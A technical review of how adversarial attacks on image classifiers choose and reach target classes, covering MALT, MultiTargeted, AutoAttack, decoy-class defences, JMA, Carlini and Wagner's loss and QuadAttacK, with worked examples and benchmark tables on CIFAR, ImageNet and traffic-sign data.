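MALT's ranking depends on gradients at the starting point, while the boundary is some distance away. Suppose that, everywhere the attack might go, v_i differs from its starting value by at most a fraction α of its starting length. The gap to class i then closes at a rate of at most (1 + α)‖v_i‖₂ per unit of input change, and at a rate of at least (1 − α)‖v_i‖₂ if the attack keeps moving in the starting direction of v_i. The true distance to the boundary between i and y therefore lies between d_i/(1 + α) and d_i/(1 − α). If the same is true of another class j, the boundary with i is certain to be nearer whenever

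d_j / d_i > (1 + α) / (1 − α).

The ranking is guaranteed only if the estimated distances differ by a factor of at least 1.22 when α = 0.1, or 3 when α = 0.5. In the first example the factor is 2, so C is certain to remain nearer than B if α is below one third. In the version where C's logit goes flat, its gradient changes by 100%, so the ranking is no longer guaranteed. This is a worst-case condition, so the ranking can stay the same under much larger changes if they affect all classes alike, as when every gradient difference shrinks by half along the way.

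Melamed and colleagues argue that gradients do change little over the distances that matter. They distinguish three scales. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between the two, the network is exactly linear; this is the microscopic scale. Over long distances, the macroscopic scale, it is highly non-linear. In between is the mesoscopic scale, the typical distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example, and there they expect the network to be almost linear. Formally, for an input of m numbers and every step s much shorter than √m, the ratio

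‖∇N(x) − ∇N(x + s)‖ / ‖∇N(x)‖

should tend to zero as m grows, where N is the network.

### What the theorem assumes

Melamed and colleagues prove a version of this for a two-layer network with a single output, N(x) = Σ u_j σ(w_j·x), summed over h hidden units. The activation function σ must be smooth, with a slope that never falls below some β > 0. A smoothed leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs, meets this condition, but the ordinary ReLU does not. Training adjusts only the first layer, which starts from random values, and the training data all lie on a linear subspace of dimension k.

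The proof relies on what training leaves alone. Gradient descent changes each w_j only by adding multiples of the training inputs, and these all lie in the subspace. The part of w_j at right angles to the subspace therefore keeps its random starting value. In those directions the trained network still behaves much like a random one, for which many small independent contributions average out. For a step of length at most R at right angles to the subspace, the gradient's component in those directions changes, with probability at least 1 − ρ, by no more than

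20·L·R·( √(ln(h/ρ) / (m − k)) + ln(1/ρ)/h ),

where L limits how fast the slope of σ can change. The component itself is at least about β in length. When m − k and h grow in proportion to m, and R grows sufficiently more slowly than √m, the change becomes negligible in comparison.

This bound is weak at realistic sizes. With L = 1, ρ = 0.01, and m − k = h = 150,000 (roughly the size of an ImageNet image), it is about 0.21·R. An L∞ budget of 4/255 allows an L2 length of up to 6.1, so the gradient could change by 1.3, while its guaranteed length is below 1 for a smoothed leaky ReLU. The theorem describes a trend in very high dimensions and gives no guarantee at this budget.

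The theoretical analysis also assumes a setting quite different from the one in which MALT operates. A network with one output has no classes to rank, and a ranking depends on differences between gradients. If the gradients of two logits are long and nearly equal, a small relative change in each can be a large change in their difference. The restriction to directions at right angles to the data is better justified, since earlier work proved that such networks have adversarial perturbations there, but a real attack may move in any direction. MALT also mostly attacks models that were adversarially trained, which means trained on perturbed images. Those images would not stay in the data's subspace, so training would change the weights outside it from their random values.

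### What the measurements show

The measurements are closer to actual use. Melamed and colleagues tested a Swin-L network trained on ImageNet and a WideResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-100, both among the more robust models available. From each test image, they moved in 100 equal steps to the edge of the usual L∞ budget, which is 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-100. They moved in a random direction in one set of runs and in the direction of the gradient in the other. At each step they computed the ratio above and the change since the previous step.

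The gradient hardly changed when the input moved in random directions. Moving the input in the gradient direction is closer to what an attack does. Each step in that direction also changed the gradient very little, but the changes added up to a larger total, which varied more between images. Only this total matters for a ranking of the classes made at the start. DeepFool and FAB avoid the problem by recomputing the gradients at each step.

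The average total was nearly the same for the two networks, although an ImageNet input has 49 times as many numbers as a CIFAR-100 input. Melamed and colleagues take this as a sign of almost linearity in adversarial directions too. But their definition requires the ratio to tend to zero as inputs grow, not stay constant. Two networks with different designs and training data also can't establish a trend.

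Melamed and colleagues also plotted the logits along the path to an adversarial example, next to the straight lines that the linear approximation predicts. The two agree closely for the images they show, except the photograph whose successful target ranked 52nd by logits, where the curves are visibly less linear. They conjecture that networks are less linear around images that are hard to attack, and that such images cause the high variance in the gradient measurements. If so, the approximation is least accurate on the images where a good choice of target matters most, because targeting the runner-up will usually work on an easily attacked image too. Even so, the approximation's ranking put a class that worked among its first nine for the photograph with the less linear curves.

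## Does a better choice of target class defeat more robust models?

An untargeted attack can miss an adversarial example that lies well within its perturbation budget. At each step, it raises the score of whichever wrong class currently scores highest, but it may never be able to reach that class. Fixing the target in advance avoids this problem if the target is reachable.

### How following the leader fails

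Suppose the input x is a single number between −1 and 1, the attack starts at x = 0, and the correct class is A. Class B's score minus A's is 0.5x − 1, and class C's score minus A's is −2x − 1.5. At x = 0 these differences are −1 and −1.5, so B is the runner-up. An attack that targets the runner-up increases x, which raises B's score relative to A's, but at x = 1 the difference is still −0.5. The classifier still predicts A, and the attack fails. An attack on C decreases x and succeeds, because at x = −1 C's score is 0.5 higher than A's.

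Extra steps would not help the failed attack, because x = 1 is already the best point for B, but a different starting point might. B and C tie at x = −0.2, and an attack that starts to the left of this point follows C and succeeds. A start drawn uniformly from the whole range has a 0.8/2 = 0.4 probability of landing there. Two random starts succeed with probability 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, and it takes ten to pass 99%. Two targeted runs, one for each wrong class, always succeed. Dividing each score gap by its gradient would make one of these runs unnecessary, because it puts B at a distance of 2, which is outside the valid range, and C at 0.75.

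The attack in this example climbs the margin loss, which is the highest wrong score minus the correct class's score. The cross-entropy loss, −log of the correct class's probability, weights every wrong class by its probability. From x = 0 it would move the attack left, because C's score changes four times as fast as B's. Multiplying all the logits by three changes no prediction, but it would give the leading wrong class more weight, and the same loss would then move the attack right, where it fails.

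### MultiTargeted

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, use a similar one-dimensional example to motivate an attack called MultiTargeted. It is a variant of projected gradient descent (PGD), the most common fixed-budget attack, which takes repeated gradient steps and moves the input back to the nearest permitted point whenever a step goes too far. Ordinary PGD uses the same loss at every restart. MultiTargeted changes the loss from one restart to the next:

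1. List the target classes, either all the wrong ones or only the T with the highest logits.
2. Divide the available restarts equally among them.
3. For each target t, climb f_t − f_y from a random starting point within the budget.
4. Count a success as soon as the classifier gives any wrong answer, whether or not it is t.

Restricting MultiTargeted to the top T classes saves time but can bring the original problem back. With T = 1, it would attack only B in the example and fail.

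Gowal and colleagues prove that if the model is linear everywhere within the budget, one run per wrong class always finds the best adversarial example. Each difference f_t − f_y then has the same slope everywhere, so the starting point doesn't matter. The margin loss, however, is the maximum of several such differences, so its graph is shaped like a valley, and an attack climbs whichever side it starts on.

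To see how often this matters, they drew a million random linear classifiers with three classes and ran ordinary PGD with two restarts. It succeeded on 96.2% of the inputs for which an adversarial example existed. It never failed when both wrong classes were reachable, but its success rate fell to 92.4% when only one was. Robust models tend to leave few wrong classes within reach, so an attack that pursues whichever wrong class currently scores highest is most likely to miss an existing adversarial example on those models.

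On real networks, Gowal and colleagues gave both methods the same number of gradient steps, up to 1.8 million per image. They tuned ordinary PGD separately for each model but kept MultiTargeted's settings fixed. MultiTargeted lowered robust accuracy further on two defended CIFAR-10 models, to 44.05% and 53.07%, compared with 44.51% and 53.70% for ordinary PGD. On a defended MNIST model, ordinary PGD lowered it further, to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted.

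They attribute the MNIST result to the network being far from linear around its inputs. An attack on a single target can then get stuck in several places, and spreading the restarts over nine targets leaves fewer for each. They found that MultiTargeted did better on a smaller MNIST model whose gradients varied less, which supports this explanation. Models trained on CIFAR-10 with perturbed images are close to linear near their inputs, and a single MultiTargeted restart per class was more effective against them than hundreds of ordinary restarts.

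Targeting only the top two classes was enough to beat ordinary PGD on three of four CIFAR-10 models and on all three ImageNet models tested. On ImageNet, a network with extra "denoising" layers looked more robust than the same network without them under ordinary PGD, but the two were about equal under MultiTargeted.

### AutoAttack and its nine targets

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) uses a similar idea in AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four. The numbers below are the forward and backward passes for an image that survives, as Melamed and colleagues count them.

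| Part of AutoAttack | Target | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy loss | None | 200 |
| APGD with a targeted loss | Nine wrong classes with the highest logits | 1,800 |
| FAB | The same nine classes | 2,727 |
| Square Attack, a random search that uses only the scores | None | 5,000 |

APGD is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It begins with steps of twice the budget and halves them when progress slows, each time returning to the best point so far. Its targeted loss is

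−(f_y − f_t) / (f₍₁₎ − (f₍₃₎ + f₍₄₎)/2),

where f₍₁₎, f₍₃₎ and f₍₄₎ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest logits at the current point. The numerator is the logit gap. The denominator makes the loss independent of the scale of the logits, as FAB's distances are. Croce and Hein's untargeted loss divides by f₍₁₎ − f₍₃₎ instead. With a target in third place, that denominator would equal the numerator. The loss would then be −1 everywhere nearby, and the attack would have no slope to follow.

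Targeted APGD left a lower robust accuracy than untargeted APGD in 35 of 36 tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The difference was usually 1 to 4 percentage points, but it reached 12.5 on one CIFAR-10 model, where robust accuracy was 48.4% under the untargeted attack and 35.9% under the targeted one. On an ImageNet model with an L∞ budget of 4/255, the figures were 32.0% and 27.7%. Targeted FAB did better than untargeted FAB in 29 of 32 tests, mostly by less than a point. Targets helped FAB less because its untargeted version already picks a class by its estimated distance at every step.

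Targeted APGD had nine runs and untargeted APGD only five, so part of the difference may come from the additional steps. Extra runs are unlikely to explain a gap of 12 points, though, since Gowal and colleagues found that adding restarts to ordinary PGD soon stopped helping. MNIST was the exception, as in Gowal's experiments. Untargeted APGD did better on six of the nine MNIST models, and Croce and Hein rely on Square Attack for that dataset.

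AutoAttack targets the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have only nine wrong classes, so AutoAttack tries them all, and a better ranking could only help it find the same adversarial examples sooner. The choice of target matters on CIFAR-100, where AutoAttack leaves 90 of the 99 wrong classes untried, and on ImageNet, where it leaves out 990 of 999.

The limit saves computation. Each additional target takes 200 passes for APGD and 303 for FAB. Trying all 999 wrong classes would raise the total for a surviving ImageNet image from 9,727 passes to about 508,000, or 52 times as many. With a fixed number of targets, the number of passes doesn't depend on the number of classes.

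### What a better ranking adds

MALT also runs targeted APGD on nine classes, but it chooses them by gap over gradient. Melamed and colleagues compared it with the full AutoAttack on nine robust models, using L∞ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The test sets had 10,000 images for CIFAR-100 and 5,000 for ImageNet, so we can convert the differences into numbers of images.

| Model | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Robust accuracy, MALT | Extra images | Speed-up |
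|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 72.58% | 38.83% | 38.79% | 4 | 3.4× |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% | 1 | 3.9× |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 73.83% | 39.18% | 39.18% | 0 | 3.4× |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 69.15% | 36.88% | 36.81% | 7 | 3.4× |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 79.18% | 59.90% | 59.84% | 3 | 5.2× |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | 78.20% | 58.88% | 58.82% | 3 | 5.2× |
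| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L+ | 77.02% | 57.96% | 57.94% | 1 | 4.9× |
| ImageNet, Swin-B | 76.22% | 56.56% | 56.54% | 1 | 5.0× |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B+ | 76.00% | 56.52% | 56.48% | 2 | 5.0× |

MALT broke 0 to 7 more images per model than AutoAttack, a gain of at most 0.07 percentage points. According to Melamed and colleagues, it also broke every image that AutoAttack did. The 22 extra successes include the photographs mentioned above, whose successful targets ranked 18th and 52nd by logit, outside the nine that AutoAttack tries. On CIFAR-100, Melamed and colleagues counted only the extra images that MALT broke through a class outside the top nine logits, because APGD's random choices can change an image's result between runs. This excludes gains from lucky runs, but it also means that the CIFAR-100 differences are not the results of one complete run minus those of another.

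The speed-up is much larger, but it arises because MALT runs one attack and AutoAttack runs four. On an image that survives, MALT takes 1,900 passes and AutoAttack takes 9,727, more than half of them in Square Attack. Running only AutoAttack's targeted APGD, with its usual nine classes, would take 1,800 passes, slightly fewer than MALT. The ranking therefore saves no time on images that survive, which on Swin-L are about three quarters of those the model initially classifies correctly. It can save some time on the others, because MALT's successes are more concentrated on the first class in its list.

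The better ranking might make it safe to leave out the other three attacks, but Croce and Hein's results suggest that this was nearly safe already. On their two CIFAR-100 models and in two tests on ImageNet, targeted APGD with the old ranking came within 0.1 points of the full AutoAttack. Those models are older and less robust than the ones MALT was tested on, so the same may not hold for newer ones. Still, running targeted APGD alone with the old ranking would probably give most of the speed-up, though it would miss adversarial examples for a few images.

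The speed-up is smaller on CIFAR-100 because AutoAttack breaks more images there with its faster parts. Those images never reach Square Attack, which lowers AutoAttack's average running time. Melamed and colleagues timed both methods on the same chip, using five random batches from each test set.

The optimiser also matters more than the ranking. When Melamed and colleagues used MALT's ranking with FAB instead of APGD on Swin-L, the attack was weaker, leaving robust accuracy at 60.64%. That is 0.80 points higher than with MALT and APGD, and also higher than with AutoAttack.

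These results don't show how much a perfect choice of targets would improve the attack. The robust accuracy measured with MALT is still only an upper bound, since some surviving image may have an adversarial example in a class that MALT didn't attack. On CIFAR-100, it is feasible to check by running APGD on all 99 wrong classes. This would take 19,800 passes per surviving image, about twice as many as AutoAttack. On ImageNet, the same test would take about 105 times as long as MALT. A smaller experiment would be to give MALT as many passes as AutoAttack, enough to attack the first 48 classes in its ranking instead of nine. If that broke hardly any more images, a better ranking could add little, at least with APGD as the attack.

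### AutoAttack remains the standard

Researchers in 2026 still test defences mainly with AutoAttack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference leaderboard for defended image classifiers. By 2022 the leaderboard covered more than 120 defences. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it listed each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy known under any attack, so a stronger attack could correct an entry without replacing AutoAttack as the standard.

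Many authors run a reduced version to save computation. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses all four parts, with the two targeted ones unchanged, but on only 1,024 images per model. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB as too weak to matter and tests a quarter of the CIFAR images. It estimates that its robust accuracies are about 0.5 points higher than the leaderboard's as a result. That difference is seven times the largest gain from MALT's ranking, so in everyday use such shortcuts affect the reported figure more than the ranking of targets does.

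*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) also proposes a way to judge the attacks themselves. It uses AttackBench to give every gradient-based attack the same number of forward and backward passes, then scores each attack by how close its perturbations come to the smallest that any tested attack found. MALT's results are hard to interpret mainly because the two methods used different amounts of computation, and a comparison on these terms would remove that difficulty.

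### Decoy classes

Untargeted attacks go to the easiest wrong class, and a defender can also exploit this. *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples* (Lindqvist, 2021) proposed a defence that gives these attacks an easy class that does no harm. For a task with k classes, the network has 2k outputs. During training, every image appears twice, once with its true label i and once with the decoy label i + k. Because the two copies are identical, the network cannot tell which label goes with which copy and should divide its probability between the two labels. A final layer then adds the probabilities of i and i + k, so both count as the answer i.

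An attack that minimizes the change needed to reach any other label finds the decoy almost at once, because the decoy is practically zero distance away. The final layer then maps the decoy back to the correct label. On CIFAR-10, the defended classifier kept 84.8% accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's untargeted L2 attack and 86.6% under DeepFool, while the same network without the defence kept under 9% in both cases. *Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail* (2020), an earlier paper on the same defence, reports that raising Carlini and Wagner's attack from 1,000 to 100,000 iterations slightly increased the defended model's accuracy.

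Fixed-budget attacks do not look for the smallest change, so Lindqvist added perturbed images to the training data to defend against them. But a simple untargeted PGD attack of seven steps still reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to 7.1%, below the undefended classifier's 10.9%. Lindqvist blames the network's small size, which can't be the whole explanation because a network of the same size with ordinary adversarial training kept 76.2% under the same attack. That 76.2% is suspiciously high, given that the best CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's tests kept 59.5% under AutoAttack. The PGD attack that defeated Target Training was therefore probably weak.

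Lindqvist also tried an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence. Lindqvist computed perturbations on a copy of the network without the final layer, then tested them on the full network. The classifier kept 76.3% accuracy against the PGD version of this attack, and the paper concludes that the defence withstands it. However, removing the final layer exposes the decoys to the attack as separate classes. With the layer in place, PGD can lower the correct answer's score only by reaching a different real class. The adaptive attack was therefore much weaker than the plain one. Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack was also weaker without the final layer, leaving accuracy at 84.2% compared with 21.3% when the layer was included.

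A targeted attack on a real class would be the natural way past the decoys, but Lindqvist used untargeted attacks in the main tests because targeted ones had proved much weaker. A fault in the test is a more likely explanation than a real difference that large. With random targets, Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack left an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier at 84.0% accuracy, only 0.3 points below its accuracy on unmodified images. In Carlini and Wagner's own experiments, the same kind of attack succeeded every time, which would have brought accuracy close to zero.

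*New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) brought decoys back in a different form. Its method, DUCAT, also doubles the network's last layer but trains the network to send perturbed images of each class to that class's decoy. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, broke it with an attack that lowers the scores of the correct class and its decoy together, giving more weight to whichever is currently higher. The attack stops only when a different real class, or that class's decoy, has the highest score. On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, one DUCAT model had a robust accuracy of 58.61% under AutoAttack and 32.01% under DAWA, although DAWA took 100 steps and AutoAttack 4,900. A longer version of DAWA that also uses specific targets reduced it to 29.52%. Across six models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the longer version left robust accuracy 10 to 29 points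 lower than AutoAttack did.

Yu and colleagues attribute AutoAttack's failure to its aim of only lowering the correct class's score. This explanation also applies to its targeted parts, because their losses compare the target with the correct class alone and ignore every other output. If the correct class scores 2, the target 3 and the decoy 5, the target has overtaken the correct class, but the decoy scores highest and the defended model still gives the right answer. Choosing a target doesn't prevent this unless the attack also checks that the target outscores every other output.

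Correcting the aim accounted for most of DAWA's gain, lowering robust accuracy by 26.6 points on the first model, while the longer search with specific targets lowered it by another 2.5. Yu and colleagues neither test nor cite Target Training, so their result does not directly show that it fails. The same approach should work against it, since an attacker can treat each class and its decoy as a single target and raise their combined probability. This isn't necessary for the version Lindqvist tested against PGD, because seven steps of an ordinary attack on the complete network were enough.

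## Where in the target region should the attack aim?

Melamed and colleagues rank classes by the ratio of logit gap to gradient difference, which compares the target only with the predicted class. Even for a linear classifier, this ratio gives only a lower bound on the distance to any wrong class except the nearest. Finding the nearest point of the target's region requires comparing the target with the other classes too.

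### A third class in the way

Suppose a classifier takes two numbers as input, with logits A = 0, B = 3·x₁ − 1 and C = 2·x₁ + x₂ − 2, and ignore the valid range of the inputs. At the origin the logits are 0, −1 and −2, so the classifier predicts A. Let C be the target. The logit gap between A and C is 2 and their gradient difference is (2, 1), so the pairwise formula gives a distance of 2/√5 ≈ 0.894 and the point (0.8, 0.4). A and C tie at 0 there, but B has a logit of 1.4, so the classifier predicts B.

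To get the answer C, the attacker has to meet two conditions at once:

2·x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2 (C is at least level with A),
x₂ − x₁ ≥ 1 (C is at least level with B).

The nearest point that meets both is (1/3, 4/3), where all three classes tie. It is √17/3 ≈ 1.374 from the origin, 54% farther than the pairwise formula predicts.

A blocked boundary can also make the pairwise formula rank targets in the wrong order. Suppose there is a fourth class with logit D = −x₂ − 1. The attacker reaches D at (0, −1), a distance of 1, with no other class in the way. The formula gives 0.894 for C and 1 for D, so it ranks C first, although D is nearer.

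### The cost of reaching a given point

The attack of Tondi and colleagues takes account of all the target's rivals, the K − 1 classes it has to overtake. Its name, JMA, stands for Jacobian-induced Mahalanobis distance attack. They write the target point as r = f(x) + d, where d is the change in the logits, and state the problem as one minimisation inside another:

min over d, with f(x) + d in the region of t, of [ min over δ, with f(x + δ) − f(x) = d, of ‖δ‖₂ ].

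They ignore the valid pixel range and replace the network with its linearisation, so the inner condition becomes Jδ = d, a system of K equations in m unknowns. An image has far more pixel values (m) than the classifier has classes (K), so many perturbations produce the same d.

The shortest of them is easy to find. Any part of δ at right angles to all K gradients leaves the logits unchanged and only adds length. The shortest δ is therefore a combination of the gradients, δ = Jᵀu for some vector u, and substituting this into Jδ = d gives JJᵀu = d. Hence

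δ(d) = Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d, with squared length ‖δ(d)‖₂² = dᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d.

The inverse exists if J has full rank, meaning that no logit's gradient is a linear combination of the others. JJᵀ has one row and one column per class. Its diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the gradients, and its other entries are the dot products between pairs of gradients, which are positive when the same change to the image raises both logits. The Mahalanobis distance in statistics has the same form, with a covariance matrix in place of JJᵀ.

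### The nearest output is not the cheapest

Suppose there are only two logits, and the predicted class's logit is 2 higher than the target's. Their gradients are perpendicular, with length 1 for the predicted class and 3 for the target. The smallest input perturbation that changes the logits by d = (d₁, d₂) then has squared length d₁² + d₂²/9, and the two logits become equal when d₂ − d₁ = 2.

| Aim | Displacement (predicted, target) | Length of the perturbation |
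|---|---|---|
| Nearest output vector | (−1, 1) | 1.054 |
| Raise only the target | (0, 2) | 0.667 |
| Cheapest point | (−0.2, 1.8) | 0.632 |

Aiming at the nearest output vector makes the perturbation 67% longer than necessary, because half of the change falls on a logit that is hard to move. The point that needs the shortest perturbation splits the change between the two logits in proportion to their squared gradient lengths, 1 to 9. The perturbation then has length 0.632, which equals the 2/√10 given by the pairwise formula, so optimising the target point doesn't improve on that formula when there are only two classes.

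Raising only the target's score takes a perturbation just 5% longer than the optimum here. Tondi and colleagues call an attack that focuses on the target's score "approximately optimal" for one-hot networks, but whether that holds depends on the gradients. If both gradients had length 1, raising only the target's score would take a perturbation of length 2, compared with 1.41 for the optimum.

Aiming at the nearest output vector can be more wasteful with more classes, because that vector leaves every logit unchanged except the highest one and the target's. Suppose the logits are 5, 3 and 0, with gradients (1, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 3, 1), and the second class is the target. Changes that raise the target's logit also raise the third, as might happen if both classes are breeds of dog. The smallest perturbation that reaches the target region still has length 0.632 and takes the logits to 4.8,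 4.8 and 1.8. The nearest output vector is (4, 4, 0), and reaching it takes a perturbation of length 1.453, because the attacker also has to cancel the rise in the third logit, even though the classifier would give the same answer without this.

LOTS, an older attack that Tondi and colleagues describe, has a similar drawback. It runs the network on real images of the target class, averages their outputs, and moves the attacked image's output towards that average. This target point is typical of the class, but it sets a value for every logit, regardless of how much the image must change to reach it.

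### Finding the cheapest point

For a one-hot network, the target region consists of all displacements d with

d_i − d_t ≤ f_t(x) − f_i(x) for every class i other than t.

Tondi and colleagues write these K − 1 inequalities as Ad ≤ b. The row of A for class i has a 1 in position i and a −1 in position t, and b_i is f_t(x) − f_i(x). The outer problem is to minimise ½dᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d subject to Ad ≤ b, a quadratic programme with a unique solution when J has full rank.

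They solve the dual problem, which has one non-negative multiplier λ_i for each rival class:

minimise ½λᵀA(JJᵀ)Aᵀλ + bᵀλ subject to λ ≥ 0.

The best multipliers give the displacement, d = −JJᵀAᵀλ, and the perturbation, δ = −JᵀAᵀλ. Written out for a one-hot network, the perturbation is

δ = Σ λ_i (∇f_t − ∇f_i), summed over all i ≠ t.

Each rival thus contributes the direction in which the target's score rises fastest relative to the rival's, weighted by the rival's multiplier. A rival that doesn't constrain the solution has a multiplier of zero. If only the predicted class has a positive multiplier, the result reduces to the pairwise formula.

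Tondi and colleagues use a solver that adjusts one multiplier at a time. In the example with the blocked boundary, the first update sets A's multiplier to 0.4, which gives the perturbation (0.8, 0.4), the pairwise answer that landed in B. The next update sets B's multiplier to 0.7, which moves the perturbation to (0.1, 1.1). One more update of each multiplier moves it to (0.31, 1.31). The multipliers converge to 5/9 and 7/9, which give (1/3, 4/3). JJᵀ has no inverse here because the example has more logits than inputs, but the dual can be solved without one.

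### Repeating the step on a real network

On a linear network, one such calculation would be enough. For real networks, JMA repeats it:

1. Compute the logits and the Jacobian at the current image.
2. Solve the dual problem to get δ.
3. Add the whole of δ and clip the result to the valid pixel range.
4. If the classifier now answers t, use a binary search along this last step to shorten it, and stop.
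5. Otherwise, undo the step, move a short distance ε in the direction of δ instead, and start again, up to 200 times.

Each round of JMA needs the full Jacobian. In Tondi and colleagues' test on a network with 2,000 ImageNet classes, a round took about 21 seconds, judging by their average times and numbers of updates. They attribute the long running times to the dual problem, although the Jacobian also grows with the number of classes.

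### Carlini and Wagner's loss

Carlini and Wagner avoid both the Jacobian and the explicit target point. For an image x′, their loss is

ℓ(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of f_i(x′) − f_t(x′), −κ ),

and the attack minimises ‖δ‖₂² + c·ℓ(x + δ). With κ = 0, the loss is zero throughout the target region and positive everywhere outside it. Tondi and colleagues object that this attack works on two logits at a time, the target and its strongest rival, and so ignores how a step affects the others. That is true of each gradient step. But the strongest rival can change from one step to the next, so the loss as a whole covers every rival.

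In the blocked example, an attack that follows this loss in small steps first moves in the direction (2, 1), which raises C relative to A. At (1/3, 1/6), B overtakes A as the strongest rival, and the next step goes in the direction (−1, 1), which puts A back ahead of B. The attack keeps alternating between the two directions, which takes it up the line x₁ = 1/3 to the three-way tie at (1/3, 4/3), the best point. Including the size of the perturbation in the objective doesn't change the result. The smallest weight c that brings the attack to C is 8/3, and with that weight or any larger one, the full objective has its minimum at this point.

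For a linear classifier, then, Carlini and Wagner's problem and JMA's have the same solution if c is large enough. Considering two logits at a time can make the search slower, but it doesn't change the solution. On a real network, c also affects where the search ends. Carlini and Wagner found that a large c makes the first steps too greedy, because they lower the loss as fast as possible without keeping the perturbation small. They therefore use binary search to find the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. In 70% of cases on MNIST, the resulting perturbation was within 5% of the best that any value of c achieved, and in 98% it was within 30%.

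*QuadAttacK* (Paniagua, Grainger and Wu, 2023) provides a test of whether it helps to handle all the rival classes at once. The attack makes a network rank K chosen classes at the top in a given order, and with K = 1 it is an ordinary targeted attack. At every step it solves a quadratic programme to find the nearest feature vector (the input to the network's last layer) that satisfies all the ordering constraints, then changes the image slightly to move its features towards that vector. It measures nearness by Euclidean distance between feature vectors, so the target point isn't the one that needs the smallest change to the image, which is what JMA looks for.

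They compared it with an extended version of Carlini and Wagner's loss on 1,000 ImageNet images with random targets. For K = 1 and 30 steps, both methods succeeded at least 98.8% of the time on the three networks below.

| Network | Mean L2 perturbation, Carlini and Wagner's loss | Mean L2 perturbation, QuadAttacK |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.53 | 1.44 |
| DenseNet-121 | 1.41 | 1.26 |
| ViT-B | 1.45 | 1.52 |

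With a single target, the quadratic programme shortened the perturbation by 6% and 11% on two networks and lengthened it by 5% on the third. Its advantage was much greater with longer lists of targets. On DenseNet-121, with five ordered targets, it succeeded 92.8% of the time, compared with 53.6% for the extended loss. With ten targets and 60 steps, the success rates were 99.6% and 13.9%. Paniagua and colleagues point out that the extended loss can also undo an order it has already achieved, so not all of this difference comes from handling the constraints together.

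### Aiming past the boundary

At the point in the target region that needs the smallest perturbation, the target class only ties with the highest-scoring other class, so even a tiny error can leave the image outside the region. Carlini and Wagner's confidence margin, κ, moves the aim further inside. When κ is above zero, the loss keeps falling until the target leads the highest-scoring other class by κ, so the attack aims for the surface where the lead equals κ. In JMA's terms, this subtracts κ from every entry of b.

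When no third class interferes, a margin of κ increases the perturbation by κ divided by the norm of the gradient difference. In the two-logit example, κ = 1 raises the required gain from 2 to 3, so the best displacement becomes (−0.3, 2.7) and the perturbation grows from 0.632 to 0.949. Paniagua and colleagues use a margin of 0.2 for the same purpose, because without one their quadratic programme would return a point on the boundary.

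Rounding is one source of small errors, because an image file stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner kept κ = 0 in their main tests and rounded the finished image. When rounding spoiled the attack, they repaired it by changing one pixel value at a time, which always worked.

They use a larger κ for attacks that must transfer to another model. With two MNIST models trained on separate halves of the data, the share of adversarial examples that also worked on the second model rose steadily with κ, approaching 100% at about κ = 20. Transferring to a model protected by defensive distillation required κ = 40.

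These values depend on the scale of the logits, which defensive distillation greatly increases. Carlini and Wagner measured the average sum of the logits' absolute values at 5.8 without the defence and 482 with it, so a margin of 20 is very large for the undefended network but small for the distilled one. Dividing κ by the norm of the gradient difference gives a margin in units of input distance, which doesn't depend on the logit scale.

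### Results on traffic signs

Tondi and colleagues compared JMA with Carlini and Wagner's attack on GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign photographs. They used 200 images that a one-hot network classified correctly, and drew a random target for each. Both attacks used a confidence margin of zero. JMA's main setting is the step length ε, while the settings for Carlini and Wagner's attack are the number of values tried for the weight and the maximum number of iterations for each value.

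| Attack | Setting | Success rate | Distortion (× 10⁻⁴) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JMA | ε = 0.05 | 81% | 1.6 | 7.4 |
| JMA | ε = 0.1 | 88% | 2.1 | 5.7 |
| JMA | ε = 0.2 | 94% | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| JMA | ε = 0.6 | 98% | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 5 weights, 500 iterations | 55% | 0.58 | 233 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 10 weights, 2,000 iterations | 75% | 0.77 | 875 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 10 weights, 5,000 iterations | 82% | 0.79 | 1,885 |

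At a success rate of just over 80%, JMA was about 250 times as fast, but its distortion was twice as high.

The meaning of "twice" is unclear because Tondi and colleagues call their measure the mean square error but print the formula for a root mean square, ‖δ‖₂ divided by the square root of the number of values in the image. By that formula, JMA's perturbations are twice as long. But the reported figures look like true mean squares, which would make JMA's perturbations only about 1.4 times as long. On the 2,000-class network, for example, JMA with ε = 1 took about six steps of length 1, and the reported distortion was 4.2 × 10⁻⁵. If that were a root mean square, the total perturbation of a 224-by-224 colour image would be only 0.016 long, about a sixtieth of a single step.

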